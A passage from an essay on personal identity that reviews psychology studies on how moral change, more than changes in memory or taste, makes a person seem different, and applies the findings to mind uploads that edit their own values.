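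Not knowing why one holds a value matters more for some values than for others. A man who can't say why he loves the piano is no worse off than many good amateurs. But if he became certain overnight that justice requires long prison sentences for petty theft, and couldn't say why, he couldn't notice his mistake, and other people might go to prison because of it.

### Which changes seem to change a person

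Mele expects his readers to agree with him about Beth. Psychologists have asked much larger groups which changes make someone seem like a different person, and respondents say that a change in moral character does so far more than a new hobby.

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Different groups read that he had lost nothing else, or that he could no longer recognise objects, remember his life, desire anything or tell right from wrong. They rated the claim that he was still Jim on a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when he had lost nothing else and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version in which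 people leaned towards saying that he was no longer Jim.

Next, 209 people imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait and change nothing else. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, other personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, and memories 39. The ratings for particular traits are more useful than these averages to somebody planning an edit.

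| What the pill removes | Average change to the person |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of rock music | 29.3% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | 29.5% |
| Wanting to be a doctor | 35.5% |
| Industriousness | 50.5% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |

An upload would more often want to add something to itself than take something away, as these pills do. In the fifth study, which is closer to that case, Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they hadn't seen for forty years, and to say how much each new trait changed the friend's true self. A new liking for classical music scored 36 per cent, generosity 61 and cruelty 71.

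These cases were imaginary, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied families who had watched a real person change. They recruited 248 volunteers, mostly spouses, from online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and honesty, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. The families rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The three groups of patients had about equal trouble with daily life, so overall severity doesn't explain the difference.

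Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. Change in moral traits was by far the best predictor of how changed the person seemed. A difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in how changed the person seemed. On the same scale, loss of language had an effect of 0.15, and memory loss had almost none.

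The study is less decisive about memory than that suggests. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same relative also rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who feels she is living with a stranger may judge her husband's honesty more harshly.

The basic finding from 2014 has held up. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful. The finding's meaning is more doubtful. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that such studies measure how similar a person seems to his old self, not whether he is still the same individual. People who say that Jim isn't Jim any more might still expect him to pay Jim's mortgage. This is a good objection to treating the results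 as evidence about survival, but they are still relevant here because Ruth's friends are talking about similarity of character.

### For better or worse

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He reportedly became so much cruder and more bad-tempered that his friends called him "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether his friends would have said this if the accident had made him nicer. The 140 participants read about either a kind Phineas who became cruel or a cruel Phineas who became kind, and rated whether he was still the same person on a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person).

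The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he improved. The difference of 0.36 standard deviations is fairly small, and both averages were on the side of his being the same person.

Tobia then tested Parfit's story of the young Russian who loses his wish to give his land to the peasants. Another 140 people read either that story or a reversed one, in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it away. They were more willing to treat the older man as the same person, free to release his wife from her promise, when he had become more generous (2.85 against 3.63, or 0.40 standard deviations). So readers may sympathize with the wife who refuses partly because they sympathize with the peasants.

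Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change is part of what identity is or merely distorts people's judgements about it. The novel *Flowers for Algernon* makes the second view more plausible. Charlie, who has a mental disability, has an operation that makes him brilliant, but he later declines. Readers tend to see the brilliant Charlie as the same man who had the operation, but to see his decline as a kind of death. If both reactions were correct, Charlie at the end would be a different person from Charlie at the beginning, even though the two are very much alike.

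People can also see a large change in someone whose values have improved. *Investigating the Moral Self* attributes to Prinz and Nichols (2016) the finding that moral change, whether for the better or for the worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. In the pill study, too, the cure for psychopathy produced one of the highest ratings.

### The good person underneath

People often say that someone who has changed has become her true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that they say this mostly about changes they approve of. In the first study, 130 people read about characters who had changed for better or worse, such as a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. They were more likely to attribute a change to a character's true self when it was an improvement. In the second study, of 201 people, the answers also depended on whether the participant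 was liberal or conservative.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants traced 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, 2.14 out of four bad ones, and 1.46 out of four neutral ones, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. The kind of change explained about 20 per cent of the variation in answers that remained after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, compared with 39 per cent in the original. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as when the character was a boss and more people saw the true self in the change for the worse than in the change for the better.

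The effect of politics was much larger than in the original, rising from 4 per cent to 35 per cent by the same measure. Both liberals and conservatives were more inclined to think that a change had brought out the true self when it was towards their own side's values. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave this idea an average of 6.11 for changes towards liberal values and 4.89 for changes towards conservative ones. Conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63 respectively.

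Optimism about human nature does not fully explain this pattern. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that even the Americans in one sample who thought worst of other people rated an improvement as truer to the person than a deterioration, by 5.92 to 4.10 out of 9. The researchers also found the preference for good changes among 551 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia.

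The participants outside the United States came from universities, so they may have had more in common with one another than with their grandparents. A contributor to the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* also objects that this research relies on a contrast between "independent" and "interdependent" cultures that many anthropologists find too vague to discuss. In a reply the institute published, Strohminger claims only that the idea of a true self appears in several quite different cultures, and accepts that further data will help show how robust the idea is.

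### How others would judge an edited upload

These studies give an upload some idea of how the people who know her will react, though no survey can establish whether Beth's values are her own. If Ruth comes to love practising and is otherwise the same, her friends will probably think she has changed fairly little. But if she practises so much that she stops visiting a friend in hospital, they will think she has become less loyal, which will trouble them far more than her new love of the piano.

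Inoshiro's friends and critics might divide the way Lee and Feldman's liberals and conservatives did. Yatima, who prizes curiosity, thinks the final outlook destroyed Inoshiro. Someone who already shared that outlook would probably say it revealed who Inoshiro had been all along.

The upload's own judgment may be no more reliable. Heiphetz (2018) reports that people expect losing a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, to change them more than losing a controversial one, such as one about abortion, and that they judge other people the same way. But *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, or no special weight, when they judge identity. An upload who had reduced her concern for others might therefore sincerely fail to see why the change could matter to her identity.

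An upload's approval of the change might also influence observers. In the online *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to call the new Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If so, an edit that also made the upload endorse its new values could make its friends more likely to see it as the same person.

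Friends who think that a sudden love of music has brought out the real Ruth could test that judgment by imagining that she had always loved music and an equally sudden edit had made her prefer sitting on the sofa. If they would call that edit tampering, they are probably judging the edits by whether they approve of the new preference, not by how it came about.
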